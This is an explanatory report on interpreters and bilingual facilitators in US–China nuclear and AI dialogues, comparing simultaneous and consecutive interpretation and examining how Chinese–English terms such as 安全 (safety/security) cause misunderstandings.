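# Interpreters and bilingual facilitators in US–China technical dialogue

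## Why do US–China technical dialogues need interpreters?

In US–China technical dialogues, American and Chinese specialists discuss subjects that require expert knowledge and affect both countries' security, such as nuclear weapons or artificial intelligence (AI). Universities, think tanks and scientific academies organize many of these meetings, and the two governments hold some themselves. The participants seldom share a first language. Unless everyone speaks English well enough, each side hears part of the discussion through an interpreter or a bilingual colleague.

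An interpreter can mislead listeners even by using a word's standard translation. Suppose that an officer of China's missile force tells American analysts that the purpose of an exercise is *weishe*, and the interpreter says "deterrence." Chinese nuclear policy experts use *weishe* to mean deterrence, and American and Chinese arms control specialists translated it that way in their joint glossary. But Kulacki (2011), in *Chickens Talking With Ducks*, pointed out that the missile force itself used *weishe* for coercion and a different word, *ezhi*, for deterrence. The Americans would think the exercise was meant to discourage an attack, when the officer meant that it was to put pressure on an opponent. Kulacki, who managed the China project at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, was warning about people who read Chinese military texts in translation. An interpreter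 in a meeting has far less time than a translator to catch the difference.

### Tracks, interpreters and facilitators

Diplomats and scholars sort these meetings by how official they are. At a Track 1 meeting, officials or military officers represent their governments. At a Track II dialogue, experts who hold no government office or attend in a private capacity discuss matters that governments also care about. A Track 1.5 dialogue is also unofficial, but serving officials join the experts in a private capacity. Wheeler (2014), in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, found no firm rule for separating Track 1.5 from Track II, and noted that some organizers keep the label Track II when only a few officials come.

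Unofficial talks let experts explore ideas while their governments keep the freedom to disown the results, as R. David Edelman, who takes part in an AI dialogue on the American side, explained in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). The unofficial setting also makes remarks harder to assess. Wheeler observed that Americans at the nuclear talks needed time to judge whether a Chinese remark signaled a coming change of policy or was only the speaker's own opinion. Small qualifying phrases can help listeners tell the difference, so interpreters have to preserve them.

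Interpreters work with speech, while translators work with text. An interpreter may speak when the speaker pauses or while the speaker is still talking. People who write about dialogues often use "translator" for both jobs. For example, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) recommends bringing translators into the room, but this report would call them interpreters. A bilingual facilitator helps run the discussion and can speak, check and explain in both languages.

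### The meetings

Two series of AI dialogues matter most here. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had completed 14 rounds by June 2026. The other series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, is hosted by the nonprofit Safe AI Forum and brings together scientists from China, Western countries and elsewhere to discuss extreme risks from AI. Its early meetings took place near Oxford in October 2023, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

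The nuclear dialogues are older, and their participants and organizers have written more about how they worked. The arms control committee of the US National Academies has held Track II talks with Chinese counterparts since 1988. Its partner is the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control. Hu Side, a former head of China's nuclear weapons laboratories, chaired the group when Wheeler wrote. In 2004 the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency began funding yearly talks in Beijing, and it soon added a second series in Hawaii. About 85 experts, officials and observers attended the Beijing round of November 2013. Pacific Forum (2024), a think tank that ran the Beijing series for most of its run, describes the participants as a mix of think tank experts, retired officials and military leaders, and serving officials and officers attending in a private capacity. The agency withdrew its support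 in 2019. By then Chinese participation had declined, and the Americans were frustrated that China would not agree to official talks, according to the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

The two governments have since taken up AI themselves. After President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental AI dialogue. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, called this the likely end of a two-year freeze, because officials had not formally discussed AI risks since a single round in May 2024. In September the two sides held a first exchange on AI within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi's state visit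 later that month, they agreed to meet again in November and to open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). On November 24, a caption in Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next round for November.

These official talks already have two names. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue", as China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports. ChinaTechNews's *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026), which draws on the White House account, uses the name "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". An interpreter who hears an American official use that name must decide whether to translate it literally or use the Chinese delegation's name.

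Public accounts of the AI dialogues contain almost nothing about their language arrangements. In the July 2026 conversation that Brookings published, Edelman and his colleague Ryan Hass look back over seven years of meetings with Tsinghua but mention neither interpreters nor the working language. In their introduction, Xiao and colleagues count the rounds and the joint project's publications, including three reports on AI terminology, but they don't mention interpreters or the working language either. FAR.AI gives venues and dates but not language arrangements. These accounts therefore do not show whether the sessions ran in English, with interpreters, or in some mixture.

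Confidentiality explains only part of this. Unofficial security dialogues normally exclude the press and public and follow the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Organizers could still publish the number of interpreters and the language of the sessions without identifying any participant.

### Who needs help with language

The plainest account comes from the nuclear dialogues. Wheeler wrote his paper at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which had helped organize the Beijing talks, and drew on comments from American participants. Language "always is a problem for both sides", he wrote. Most of the Americans neither read nor spoke Chinese. Nearly all the Chinese participants had some English, but often not enough to discuss complex nuclear issues at length. Wheeler gives no count and reports no test of anyone's ability, so this is an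 informed impression.

An American who knew no Chinese depended on the interpreter for every sentence a colleague spoke in Chinese, and everyone in the room knew it. A Chinese participant with fair English might follow the first half of an argument and lose the second, which is much harder for others to notice. Some Chinese participants spoke excellent English, including Major General Yao Yunzhu of the Academy of Military Science, a frequent participant who had studied in the United States.

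Interpreters hired by the organizers might work in the organized sessions, Wheeler reported, but normally not at group meals or in conversations on the sidelines. Unofficial dialogues may run for two or three days and mix large plenary sessions with smaller groups, working lunches and dinners, and receptions. A good deal of the contact between delegations therefore took place without professional interpreters.

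At a dinner without an interpreter, the participants who most need one can talk only to their own delegation or to whoever happens to be bilingual. That is a real loss if informal contact builds relationships, as people who run such meetings believe. Guest and colleagues advise organizers to choose places that allow shared meals and excursions for this reason. They base their advice on a practitioner's handbook of Track II diplomacy and on the history of the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists from both sides of the Cold War together to discuss nuclear arms.

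Wheeler also believed that the language barrier reduced what the Americans learned, often hampering attempts to draw significant findings from ambiguous discussions in Beijing and Hawaii. It is difficult to say how much of the ambiguity came from language, because his paper describes several other obstacles in the same meetings: much repetition, official complaints that Chinese participants recited round after round, and a practiced skill at avoiding unwelcome questions. A listener who hears a vague answer through an interpreter has few ways to tell whether the speaker was evasive or the interpretation was poor. Wheeler reprints a passage from an American group that visited Beijing in September 2012, which reported that its Chinese counterparts "could not or would not" separate national from regional missile defenses. The group did not blame language, but its wording shows how unsure a delegation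 can remain about why an answer was unsatisfying.

Perfect interpretation would not have ended the main dispute in the nuclear talks either. Kulacki attributed the deadlock largely to China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. American analysts discounted the pledge, and Chinese participants resented this. He thought differences in vocabulary made the dispute worse, but the two sides also disagreed about what prevents a nuclear war. Hass gave a reason unrelated to language for the failure of the 2024 official talks on AI. In Brookings' July conversation, he blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which had left each side expecting a different agenda.

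Keeping to technical subjects is one way around the language barrier. Li Bin, a Chinese physicist and arms control scholar whom Wheeler quotes, recalled that China's nuclear weapons institutes began sending scientists to international meetings in the late 1980s. At first the scientists joined only the more technical discussions, such as those on the consequences of nuclear war or on verifying reductions, and relied on graphs and formulas. The institutes later sent younger colleagues to train at American universities and laboratories, and most of them went on to play important roles in dialogues with other countries. AI researchers can presumably rely on equations and test results in the same way, but these help less when the conversation turns to what a government intends or would accept.

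Guest and colleagues start from a more hopeful view than Wheeler's, writing that AI experts, including those in China, often know English well. They infer this from an account of organizing a cross-cultural AI workshop, the use of English at the large AI conferences, and the general spread of English as a common language. This evidence is indirect, and the conferences are a biased sample because researchers with weak English are less likely to attend. The three authors acknowledge this problem, and expect that some talented people in the field lack advanced English and may therefore miss such events.

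The two accounts can be reconciled because they describe different groups. Wheeler was describing officers, officials and nuclear specialists up to 2014. Guest, Aird and Heide were considering meetings mainly of people with a technical background in AI, a field whose researchers meet and publish largely in English. They also accept that barriers may remain, because the discussions are likely to be extremely technical and some safety terms have different shades of meaning in the two languages. Reading papers and giving a prepared talk in English is also easier than arguing about policy in it for two days. A meeting of computer scientists would probably need less help than a dialogue such as the Brookings–Tsinghua one, which covers national security and includes former officials. Neither account suggests that the American participants could take part in Chinese.

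### Three remedies

Guest and colleagues suggest three ways for organizers to lower the barrier. Their advice deserves some weight because Heide helped develop the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and later co-founded the forum that hosts them. But their report came out on October 31, 2023, the date FAR.AI gives for that first meeting, and they acknowledged that they had limited experience with AI safety dialogues. They drew on neighboring fields and had not compared meetings run in different ways.

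Organizers can favor particularly fluent English speakers when sending invitations, but the three authors warn that this may exclude otherwise promising participants. The loss could be considerable, since they also want people who are well connected to the groups a dialogue hopes to influence, will look beyond official positions, and have good interpersonal skills. Each requirement shrinks a list that was already short for nuclear dialogues, where Wheeler found China reluctant to send its most knowledgeable and best-connected strategists. Selecting for fluent English may also bring in more people whose role is to explain policy to Americans, as Wheeler thought China had chosen General Yao to do on nuclear policy, and fewer who do the technical work.

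Another remedy is for experts to write glossaries that explain the nuances of technical terms in each language. Guest and colleagues add that compiling a glossary may itself promote cooperation. A glossary can settle the meaning of a term in advance, but it isn't enough to help a participant with limited English follow and join a long, unscripted discussion.

A meeting needs interpreters for that, and the three authors recommend looking for people who know the subject, such as machine learning, as well as both languages. They say the drawback of using interpreters is that participants have to wait for each translation, so they cannot talk as freely as people who share a language. The length of the wait depends largely on whether the interpreter talks after the speaker or at the same time.

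## Should the interpretation be simultaneous or consecutive?

In consecutive interpretation, the speaker pauses after each passage while the interpreter repeats it in the other language, so every remark takes about twice as long. In simultaneous interpretation, the interpreter talks at the same time as the speaker, only a few seconds behind. Simultaneous interpretation is usually better for a large meeting because it leaves nearly twice as much time for discussion. Consecutive interpretation is worth the extra time when participants need to settle exactly what someone meant or agree on wording.

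### What the interpreter does

A consecutive interpreter usually sits at the table with a notepad. While someone speaks, the interpreter listens, works out how the points connect, and writes notes. *Differentiating Interpreting Types* explains that interpreters rely on notes because a speech may last a few minutes or more before their turn. The notes are memory prompts rather than a transcript. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the news agency AFP photographed the notes on an interpreter's desk. They mixed Chinese and English and included "FCC", "blockade", "rare-earth elements" and "grain", according to Financial News' *Interpreter's Notes Mention FCC, Rare-Earth Elements, and the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). A reader could guess the topics from these words but couldn't tell what either president had said about them.

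In consecutive interpretation, the interpreter waits for the speaker to stop, then conveys the passage in the other language from notes and memory. Before starting to interpret, the interpreter has heard the whole passage and can ask the speaker to repeat a figure.

A simultaneous interpreter has to begin without knowing how the speech, or even the current sentence, will end. Jones, an interpreter at the European Commission, describes both problems in *Introducing simultaneous interpreting*, a guide for trainers. The interpreter may not know whether the speaker will come out for or against a proposal. The current sentence may turn out to be negative, or an adverb near the end may change when the speaker wants something to happen.

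Simultaneous interpreters adjust their lag, the seconds between the speaker's words and their own. A longer lag lets them hear more of a sentence before they start, so they guess less, but they have to remember more while new words keep arriving. They also split long sentences into several short ones, which trainers call the salami technique, and anticipate what the speaker will say. Jones advises beginners who have missed something to stay silent, because a plausible invention can be disastrous.

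Simultaneous interpreters work with headphones and a microphone in a soundproof booth with a window onto the room. The participants also need microphones and earpieces, and a technician normally looks after the system. The interpreters hear only what comes through their headphones, so if someone mutters an objection away from a microphone, only people who know the speaker's language will understand it.

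Simultaneous interpreters normally work in pairs and switch every 20 to 30 minutes. According to *Informativeness across Interpreting Types*, they work close to the limit of their mental capacity most of the time, so a slightly faster speaker or a string of figures can make them miss something. The partner who is off microphone writes down numbers and looks up terms. One pair can cover both directions between Chinese and English for an ordinary working day, but organizers who add a working lunch and an evening session need a third interpreter or a second pair.

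*Effects of source language duration on note-decoding effectiveness* (2026) cites an experiment by Yan and colleagues in which interpreters faced significantly higher mental demand in consecutive interpretation than in simultaneous, contrary to the common assumption that consecutive is easier. The hard part was the second stage, when they had to retrieve the passage from memory and put it into words. Higher mental demand during a task doesn't necessarily mean more tiredness at the end of a day, and consecutive interpreters get short breaks when participants hesitate or consult each other. Still, the finding is a reason not to have one consecutive interpreter work a two-day meeting alone.

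### Whispered interpretation and mixed arrangements

Whispered interpretation is simultaneous interpretation without a booth. The interpreter sits beside or just behind one or two listeners and speaks quietly. This needs no equipment and adds no time to the meeting, so it is useful when only one or two members of a delegation struggle with the working language. But the interpreter has to hear the speaker over the noise of the room and their own voice, and people in nearby seats hear both the speaker and the interpreter. Two or three interpreters whispering at one table quickly become a nuisance.

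Whispered interpretation also works in only one direction. A Chinese physicist can follow an American's argument through a whispering interpreter, but when the physicist answers in Chinese, the interpreter has to switch to consecutive because the Americans across the table cannot hear a whisper. This mixture suits meetings like the nuclear dialogues, where mainly the Chinese side could follow some of the other side's language.

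Organizers can also use different modes in different rooms, with simultaneous interpretation in the plenary session, where there is a booth, and consecutive interpretation in the small groups, where there isn't. The small groups then need interpreters too. If the plenary pair splits up to cover two groups, each of them works alone, and if they then interpret at lunch, they lose the rest they need before the afternoon session.

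### How much time each mode takes

Consecutive interpretation takes about as long as the original speech, so it leaves only about half of a session for original speech. American and Soviet leaders used to need eight hours for four hours of conversation when they relied on it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Leaders Will Get Simultaneous Translations*. Simultaneous interpretation adds almost no time, so nearly the whole session is available for original speech.

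For a session of 90 minutes with 20 participants, the difference looks like this:

| | Consecutive (*r* = 1) | Simultaneous (*r* near 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 45 minutes | about 90 minutes |
| Time for each person | 2 minutes 15 seconds | about 4 minutes 30 seconds |
| Two-minute remarks that fit | 22 | about 45 |

With consecutive interpretation, everyone can make one two-minute remark but almost nobody can reply, whereas simultaneous interpretation gives everyone time to speak and then answer someone else. Simultaneous interpretation still loses a little time to lag, about three minutes over the session if participants wait four seconds after each remark for the interpreter to finish.

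Consecutive interpreters can save some time by being more concise than the speaker. At *r* = 0.75, the session holds 51 minutes of speech, or a little over two and a half minutes per person. Organizers can save more by having interpreters render only the Chinese remarks, so that Chinese participants listen to the English ones without interpretation. If half the speech is in Chinese, *r* falls to 0.5 on average, the session holds 60 minutes of speech, and each person gets three minutes. But Chinese participants whose English is only fair would then have more trouble following the discussion.

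The number of people matters as much as the mode. In an hour with consecutive interpretation, five people share 30 minutes of speech. Each gets six minutes, more than in the 20-person plenary with simultaneous interpretation.

### What governments chose

American and Soviet negotiators used only consecutive interpretation until 1985. Pavel Palazhchenko, who interpreted for Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, told the Russian International Affairs Council that the two countries first used simultaneous interpretation that summer in Helsinki, when Secretary of State George Shultz met Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze. He called the introduction of simultaneous interpretation into negotiations between states the main breakthrough of the postwar period. The two governments could have switched years earlier, because the technique was much older. Palazhchenko had learned it on a Moscow course that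 trained simultaneous interpreters for the United Nations, as he recalled in Arms Control Today's *Translating Goals Into Agreements*.

The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from Helsinki records that Shultz showed Shevardnadze the simultaneous interpretation equipment, called it an experiment, and invited him to object if it did not work. Time's *East-West* reports that Shultz later credited it with letting them cover in three hours what would otherwise have taken longer.

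When the two men met again in New York that October, Shultz proposed that the interpreters work simultaneously but switch to consecutive interpretation if either side wanted to go more slowly, since some items would need more care. Shevardnadze agreed to raise his hand when he wanted clarification, and added that this would not be a sign of protest. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that meeting also records that, partway through, he looked toward the interpreters and said this was a better way of using the time. The Geneva summit in November used the same method. A Soviet official told the Los Angeles Times that Gorbachev had only two days there and wanted to use all of the time productively.

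The New York meeting also shows that the time saved by simultaneous interpretation doesn't necessarily go to discussion. Shevardnadze worked through medium-range missiles, radars, nuclear tests, chemical weapons, air travel and a fusion reactor before Shultz gave any substantial reply. When Shevardnadze asked whether he was taking too long, Shultz answered that he was watching the pile of briefing papers shrink and told him to go on. Simultaneous interpretation made the long prepared statement faster, but organizers who want discussion also need a chair who will cut opening remarks short.

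American and Chinese leaders now use simultaneous interpretation for some of their longest meetings. Yang and Wan (2022), in *China-US five-hour meeting in Bali thoroughly communicated*, reported that Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Secretary of State Antony Blinken used it throughout their meeting of more than five hours in July 2022. Presidents Xi and Biden also used it at their four-hour summit in California in November 2023, according to Wang's briefing afterwards. Zhang (2023), in *Summit a milestone in relations, FM says*, added that leaders and senior officials often wear earpieces at such meetings to save time and cover more of the agenda. With consecutive interpretation at *r* = 1, the Bali meeting would have taken more than ten hours and the summit about eight.

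Both accounts come from Chinese state media, which presented the interpretation as a sign that the talks were thorough or efficient. The outlets had an interest in making the meetings sound productive, but little reason to misreport whether the interpretation was simultaneous or consecutive.

The evidence on later meetings is thinner. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, footage of the opening remarks showed American officials putting on headphones and Xi speaking for a few seconds before the interpreter began. Trump did not get an earpiece in until about ten seconds after the interpreter started, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump, 79, Fails to Put in Earpiece On Time for Xi* (2025). The earpieces and the short delay suggest simultaneous interpretation, at least for the opening. The leaders talked for about an hour and 40 minutes in all, according to Michigan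 Public's *Trump-Xi meeting concludes after days of build-up* (2025).

Trump and Xi's Beijing meeting on May 14, 2026 lasted about two hours, according to WOKV's *The Latest* (2026). The interpreters' photographed notes do not show which mode they used, because simultaneous interpreters also jot down names and figures. Before the September summit, Schmitz (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* that the leaders were expected to discuss AI, but did not say how the interpreters would work.

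Each minute saved by simultaneous interpretation matters more in a Track II dialogue, where 20 people may want to speak, than at a summit with two main speakers. But simultaneous interpretation may also be harder to do well in a dialogue. Governments can call on experienced diplomatic interpreters who know the leaders' usual positions, while an organizer who hires a team for two days may get interpreters who have never heard the participants speak.

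### Why Chinese and English are a difficult pair

English usually puts a long description after the noun it describes (right-branching), while Chinese puts it before (left-branching). Wang and Gu, researchers at the University of Leeds and Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, studied the effect of this difference by observing three professionals interpret the same speech at a real event.

A sentence from an imaginary AI dialogue shows the problem. A Chinese speaker wants to tell the Americans: "We oppose releasing the weights of models that can help nonspecialists make biological weapons." Weights are the numbers that a model has learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers. In Chinese the sentence is 我们反对公开能够帮助非专业人员制造生物武器的模型的权重. The interpreter hears its parts in this order:

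| What the interpreter hears | What the interpreter still does not know |
|---|---|
| "we oppose releasing" | What the speaker wants to hold back |
| "can help nonspecialists make biological weapons" | Whether this describes data, instructions, software or something else |
| "models" | Whether the speaker means the models themselves or something belonging to them |
| "weights" | Nothing important |

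The interpreter can wait for the last word, holding the whole description in memory while the speaker starts the next sentence, or guess and say, "We oppose releasing models that can help nonspecialists make biological weapons." That is a different policy, because a company can let the public use a model online while keeping its weights private, and this speaker has not objected to that. A good interpreter will add "or rather, their weights" a moment later, if the next sentence leaves time.

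Interpreting from English into Chinese causes the reverse problem. An interpreter who hears "We oppose releasing the weights of models" could already produce a complete Chinese sentence, before the speaker has said which models. If the interpreter does so, using the salami technique, the Chinese listeners first hear opposition to releasing any model's weights, then hear the limit as a separate remark. An official who writes down the first sentence and misses the second will record the wrong American position.

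Other small words also come late in the phrase in Chinese. To say "before independent testing is complete", a speaker begins with a word meaning roughly "at", describes the completed testing, and then says *zhiqian*, "before". If the last word is *zhihou*, the phrase means "after". An interpreter who starts the English sentence without waiting for that word does not know whether the speaker wants a release before or after testing is complete.

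Large numbers are hard to interpret because English and Chinese group them differently. English counts in thousands, millions and billions. Chinese has units for ten thousand (*wan*) and a hundred million (*yi*), so a model with 175 billion parameters has 1,750 *yi* of them in Chinese. In simultaneous mode, the interpreter has to convert the figure while listening to what follows. A mistake can make the figure wrong by a factor of ten or more, and the listener may have no reason to suspect it.

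Technical speech also contains little of the repetition and filler that give an interpreter a chance to catch up in ordinary conversation. In a phrase such as "pre-deployment frontier model safety evaluation requirements", every word matters, and the interpreter must also work out which words belong together. A specialist who reads such phrases from a script at full speed is among the hardest speakers to interpret simultaneously.

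Slides help if the interpreters have seen them beforehand. A formula on the screen needs less explanation because participants on both sides can read the symbols. But because the interpretation lags behind the speech, the speaker may be pointing at the next curve by the time listeners hear "this curve". Speakers can avoid this by naming the curve ("the red curve") and waiting a few seconds before changing slides.

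Interpreters at United Nations conferences often have the speaker's script in the booth. Zhao and Pöchhacker (2025), in *Quality in simultaneous interpreting with text*, noted that little was known about whether this improves the interpretation, and examined English–Chinese recordings from a UN conference to find out. A script shows the end of a sentence in advance, which an interpreter working from Chinese otherwise lacks. But it also takes attention away from listening, and the speaker may depart from it. For a technical talk, getting the figures and terms early is probably worth those drawbacks.

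### Which mode is more accurate?

Many people assume that consecutive interpretation is more accurate because the interpreter has notes and has heard the whole passage. Few researchers have compared the modes directly. Gile, in *Consecutive vs. Simultaneous*, had ten interpreters in each mode interpret the same English speech into French. His theory treats listening, remembering and speaking as efforts that compete for limited attention, so he expected the better mode to depend on the kind of difficulty. He looked at false starts, unfinished sentences, unimportant modifiers, digressions and expressions with no direct equivalent in French.

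Consecutive interpretation did better on unfinished sentences, as he had predicted. A consecutive interpreter has heard the speaker abandon the sentence and can leave it out, while a simultaneous interpreter may already be halfway through it. People often abandon sentences in an unscripted technical argument, so this result probably carries over to a dialogue. It does not mean that consecutive interpretation is more accurate in general, and the experiment used only one speech and two languages with fairly similar word order.

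The Chinese–English studies of simultaneous interpretation show what strains interpreters but don't include a consecutive group for comparison. *Omission in simultaneous interpreting* examined five Mandarin interpreters at a pop singer's televised press conference in English. It found that differences in word order were a trigger for omissions, because reordering one sentence uses up capacity the interpreter needs for the next. A larger study, *Propositional information loss in English-to-Chinese simultaneous conference interpreting* (2019), looked for information lost by 17 interpreters and interviewed three about the losses. These interpreters were working into Chinese, their stronger language, but a pair covering both directions of a dialogue also has to work into English.

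Consecutive interpreters also change what speakers say. Tang (2014), in *An Empirical Study of Explicitation Patterns in Consecutive Interpreting*, recorded 12 professionals and 12 novices interpreting two seven-minute speeches, one from Chinese and one from English. She then asked them about their choices and compared their answers with their notes. The professionals made significantly more changes than the novices that spelled out what the speaker had only implied. For instance, they added more connecting words between clauses and more words that strengthened the speaker's attitude. Such additions often help the listener, but if a Chinese expert deliberately leaves open whether one event caused another, an interpreter who adds "therefore" makes the expert appear to claim that it did. Tang cautioned that the sample was small, the speeches short and the setting artificial.

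Her comparison also shows why experiments on students are a poor guide to professional performance. The novices added words more often to gain time or to fill gaps in what they had understood, while the professionals added more to make the message clearer. Counting students' additions would therefore give the wrong idea of how often professionals add words and why. Student studies are more useful for finding which sentences cause trouble than for predicting how many errors a professional will make.

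Courtroom studies have a different limitation. Witnesses mostly give short answers to short questions, so a consecutive interpreter has little to remember. These exchanges resemble a question-and-answer session in a dialogue, but not a four-minute statement on how a country evaluates its models. Courts also want the interpreter to reproduce every hesitation, while dialogue participants mostly want to understand the argument.

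This evidence is too weak for organizers to choose a mode on accuracy alone. It better supports choosing interpreters who know the subject and sending them the slides than using one mode for the whole meeting.

### Is the slower mode worth it?

Supporters of consecutive interpretation often value the time it gives people to think, but this benefit is uneven. A Chinese participant who understands English can prepare an answer to an American's question while the interpreter puts it into Chinese. An American who knows no Chinese can't understand that answer until the interpreter puts it into English, and is then expected to reply immediately. The American can think only while the interpreter is rendering the American's own words. A chair who wants everyone to have time to think can call a two-minute pause, which takes much less time than interpreting a whole session consecutively.

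A better argument for consecutive interpretation is that participants can correct mistakes. Everyone hears both versions, one after the other, and a bilingual participant can object at once that the interpreter has said "deterrence" where the speaker meant coercion. In simultaneous interpretation, bilingual participants usually take out their earpieces and listen to the original, so the only people who hear a mistake are those least able to notice it. Organizers can ask one bilingual colleague to keep an earpiece in and check the interpretation against the original, but that is tiring and leaves the colleague little attention for the discussion.

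Consecutive interpretation helps note-takers by giving them more time, but it does not give an exact record. They write down the interpreter's version, with whatever the interpreter added or left out, and the interpreter's own notes are of little use to anyone else. Palazhchenko, who interpreted at the summits of the 1980s, says in WHYY's *Gorbachev's interpreter* that the best summit deals are written down. If a dialogue needs an exact record of a proposal, the participants should put the text on a screen in both languages and agree on it.

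Despite these benefits, consecutive interpretation takes more time and damages the conversation. In a 20-person meeting, a participant who disagrees may wait through the rest of the statement, its interpretation, and two or three other speakers before answering, and by then the discussion has moved on. People who know they will speak only once also have a reason to make their turn long and safe. This gives experts a further incentive to recite official positions, which Wheeler found they already tended to do at the nuclear talks.

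### Choosing a mode for each session

Simultaneous interpretation suits plenary sessions, prepared talks and any discussion among more than about ten people who need help with language. It also suits a fast argument among specialists, if they use the microphones and speak one at a time. Several days ahead, speakers should send the interpreters their slides, their texts and a list of the figures they plan to mention.

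Consecutive interpretation suits a group of four to six people who are working out what a term means or drafting a joint statement. They need to see and question each word anyway, and the group is small enough for everyone to get a fair share of the time. It also suits a sensitive private exchange between the heads of the two delegations, who may not want a technician and a sound system in the room. If only one or two people don't speak English, an interpreter can whisper to them and interpret their replies consecutively. This also works at dinner, as long as the interpreter has time to eat.

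For the main sessions of an AI dialogue, the rule that Shultz and Shevardnadze agreed on in 1985 is still a good one. The interpreters work simultaneously until someone raises a hand, then go over the difficult passage consecutively so that bilingual participants can check it. If they handle ten minutes of speech this way in a 90-minute session, those ten minutes take 20, and the session still has room for 80 minutes of speech in total, or four minutes for each of 20 people. The chair should explain the rule at the start and be the first to use it, because few participants want to admit that they haven't understood.

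## Which AI terms go wrong between English and Chinese?

A raised hand helps only if someone notices a problem. Participants are least likely to notice when the interpreter has used a normal translation and the listener has taken it to mean something else. AI terms go wrong between English and Chinese in four main ways:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| One Chinese word covers two English ones | 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security" |
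| One English word has several Chinese translations | "Agent" can be 智能体 (*zhinengti*, "intelligent body") or 代理 (*daili*, "acting for someone else") |
| Specialists and officials understand the same term differently | 对齐 (*duiqi*, "line up evenly") is the technical term for AI alignment and also an everyday word |
| A new term has no settled translation | Chinese technologists argued over a word for "token" until officials chose one in 2026 |

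### Safety or security?

English speakers mostly use "safety" for protection from accidents and faults, and "security" for protection from people who intend harm. Chinese has one word for both, 安全. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) pointed this out when Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The institute's old and new names are identical in a word-for-word Chinese translation.

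Sheehan (2024) explained in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that a Chinese official who talks about AI *anquan* may mean the extreme risks that Western scientists call AI safety, the protection of AI models from hackers, or the control of politically sensitive content. When the context doesn't show which is meant, Sheehan writes "safety/security". An interpreter can say "safety and security" instead, but this risks promising more than the speaker did.

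Suppose that a Chinese official offers to use the planned US–China channel for AI incidents by saying 我们愿意通报人工智能安全事件 (*women yuanyi tongbao rengong zhineng anquan shijian*), "we are willing to report AI *anquan* incidents." The official is thinking of accidents. The interpreter has at least four ways to put the offer into English:

| What the interpreter says | What an American is likely to picture |
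|---|---|
| "We are willing to report AI safety incidents." | A system that shuts down part of a power grid by mistake |
| "We are willing to report AI security incidents." | Hackers who steal a model, or use one to attack the grid |
| "We are willing to report AI safety and security incidents." | Both, which is a larger offer than the official made |
| "We are willing to report AI incidents." | Whatever the listener's own agency deals with |

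An interpreter with a background in computing might well choose "security", because 安全事件 is the usual Chinese term for a security incident on a computer network. The Americans would then ask how China decides who is behind an attack. The official, who had offered to report malfunctions, would wonder why they had changed the subject to hacking. The opposite mistake is just as easy. If the official meant attacks and the interpreter says "safety", the Americans may send engineers to the next meeting instead of people who investigate intrusions.

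Interpreting into Chinese can be harder still. An American who wants to calm the discussion might say, "This is a safety issue, not a security issue." Word for word, that becomes 这是安全问题，不是安全问题 (*zhe shi anquan wenti, bu shi anquan wenti*), "This is an *anquan* issue, not an *anquan* issue." The interpreter has to spell out the difference, for instance by saying that the issue is preventing accidents, not stopping attacks. A simultaneous interpreter may already have said 安全问题 before hearing "not a security issue."

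Speakers can often remove the ambiguity by adding a word. 国家安全 (*guojia anquan*) means only "national security". Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) uses that phrase alongside 人工智能安全 (*rengong zhineng anquan*), "AI safety", to describe the London meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. But the meeting was about AI-enabled attacks. According to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the scientists warned that people with little technical skill would soon gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. English speakers would usually call that a security problem, although a dialogue on safety took it up, so an interpreter can't rely on a meeting's name to choose the right word.

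### The official English titles

China's official translators haven't settled on one English word for 安全 (*anquan*) either. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which President Xi introduced in October 2023, calls for countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security" (发展和安全并重, *fazhan he anquan bingzhong*). It also lists four qualities that AI technology should have more of. The first is 安全性 (*anquanxing*, "*anquan*-ness"), which the ministry translates as "secure". About nine months later, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) listed the same four qualities in the same order, but its English list begins with "safety".

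TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, uses both "safety" and "security" in one document. Its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 has "Safety" in the English title and "development and security" among the principles (AGORA, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, 2024). Version 2.0, released a year later, kept "Safety" in its title (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

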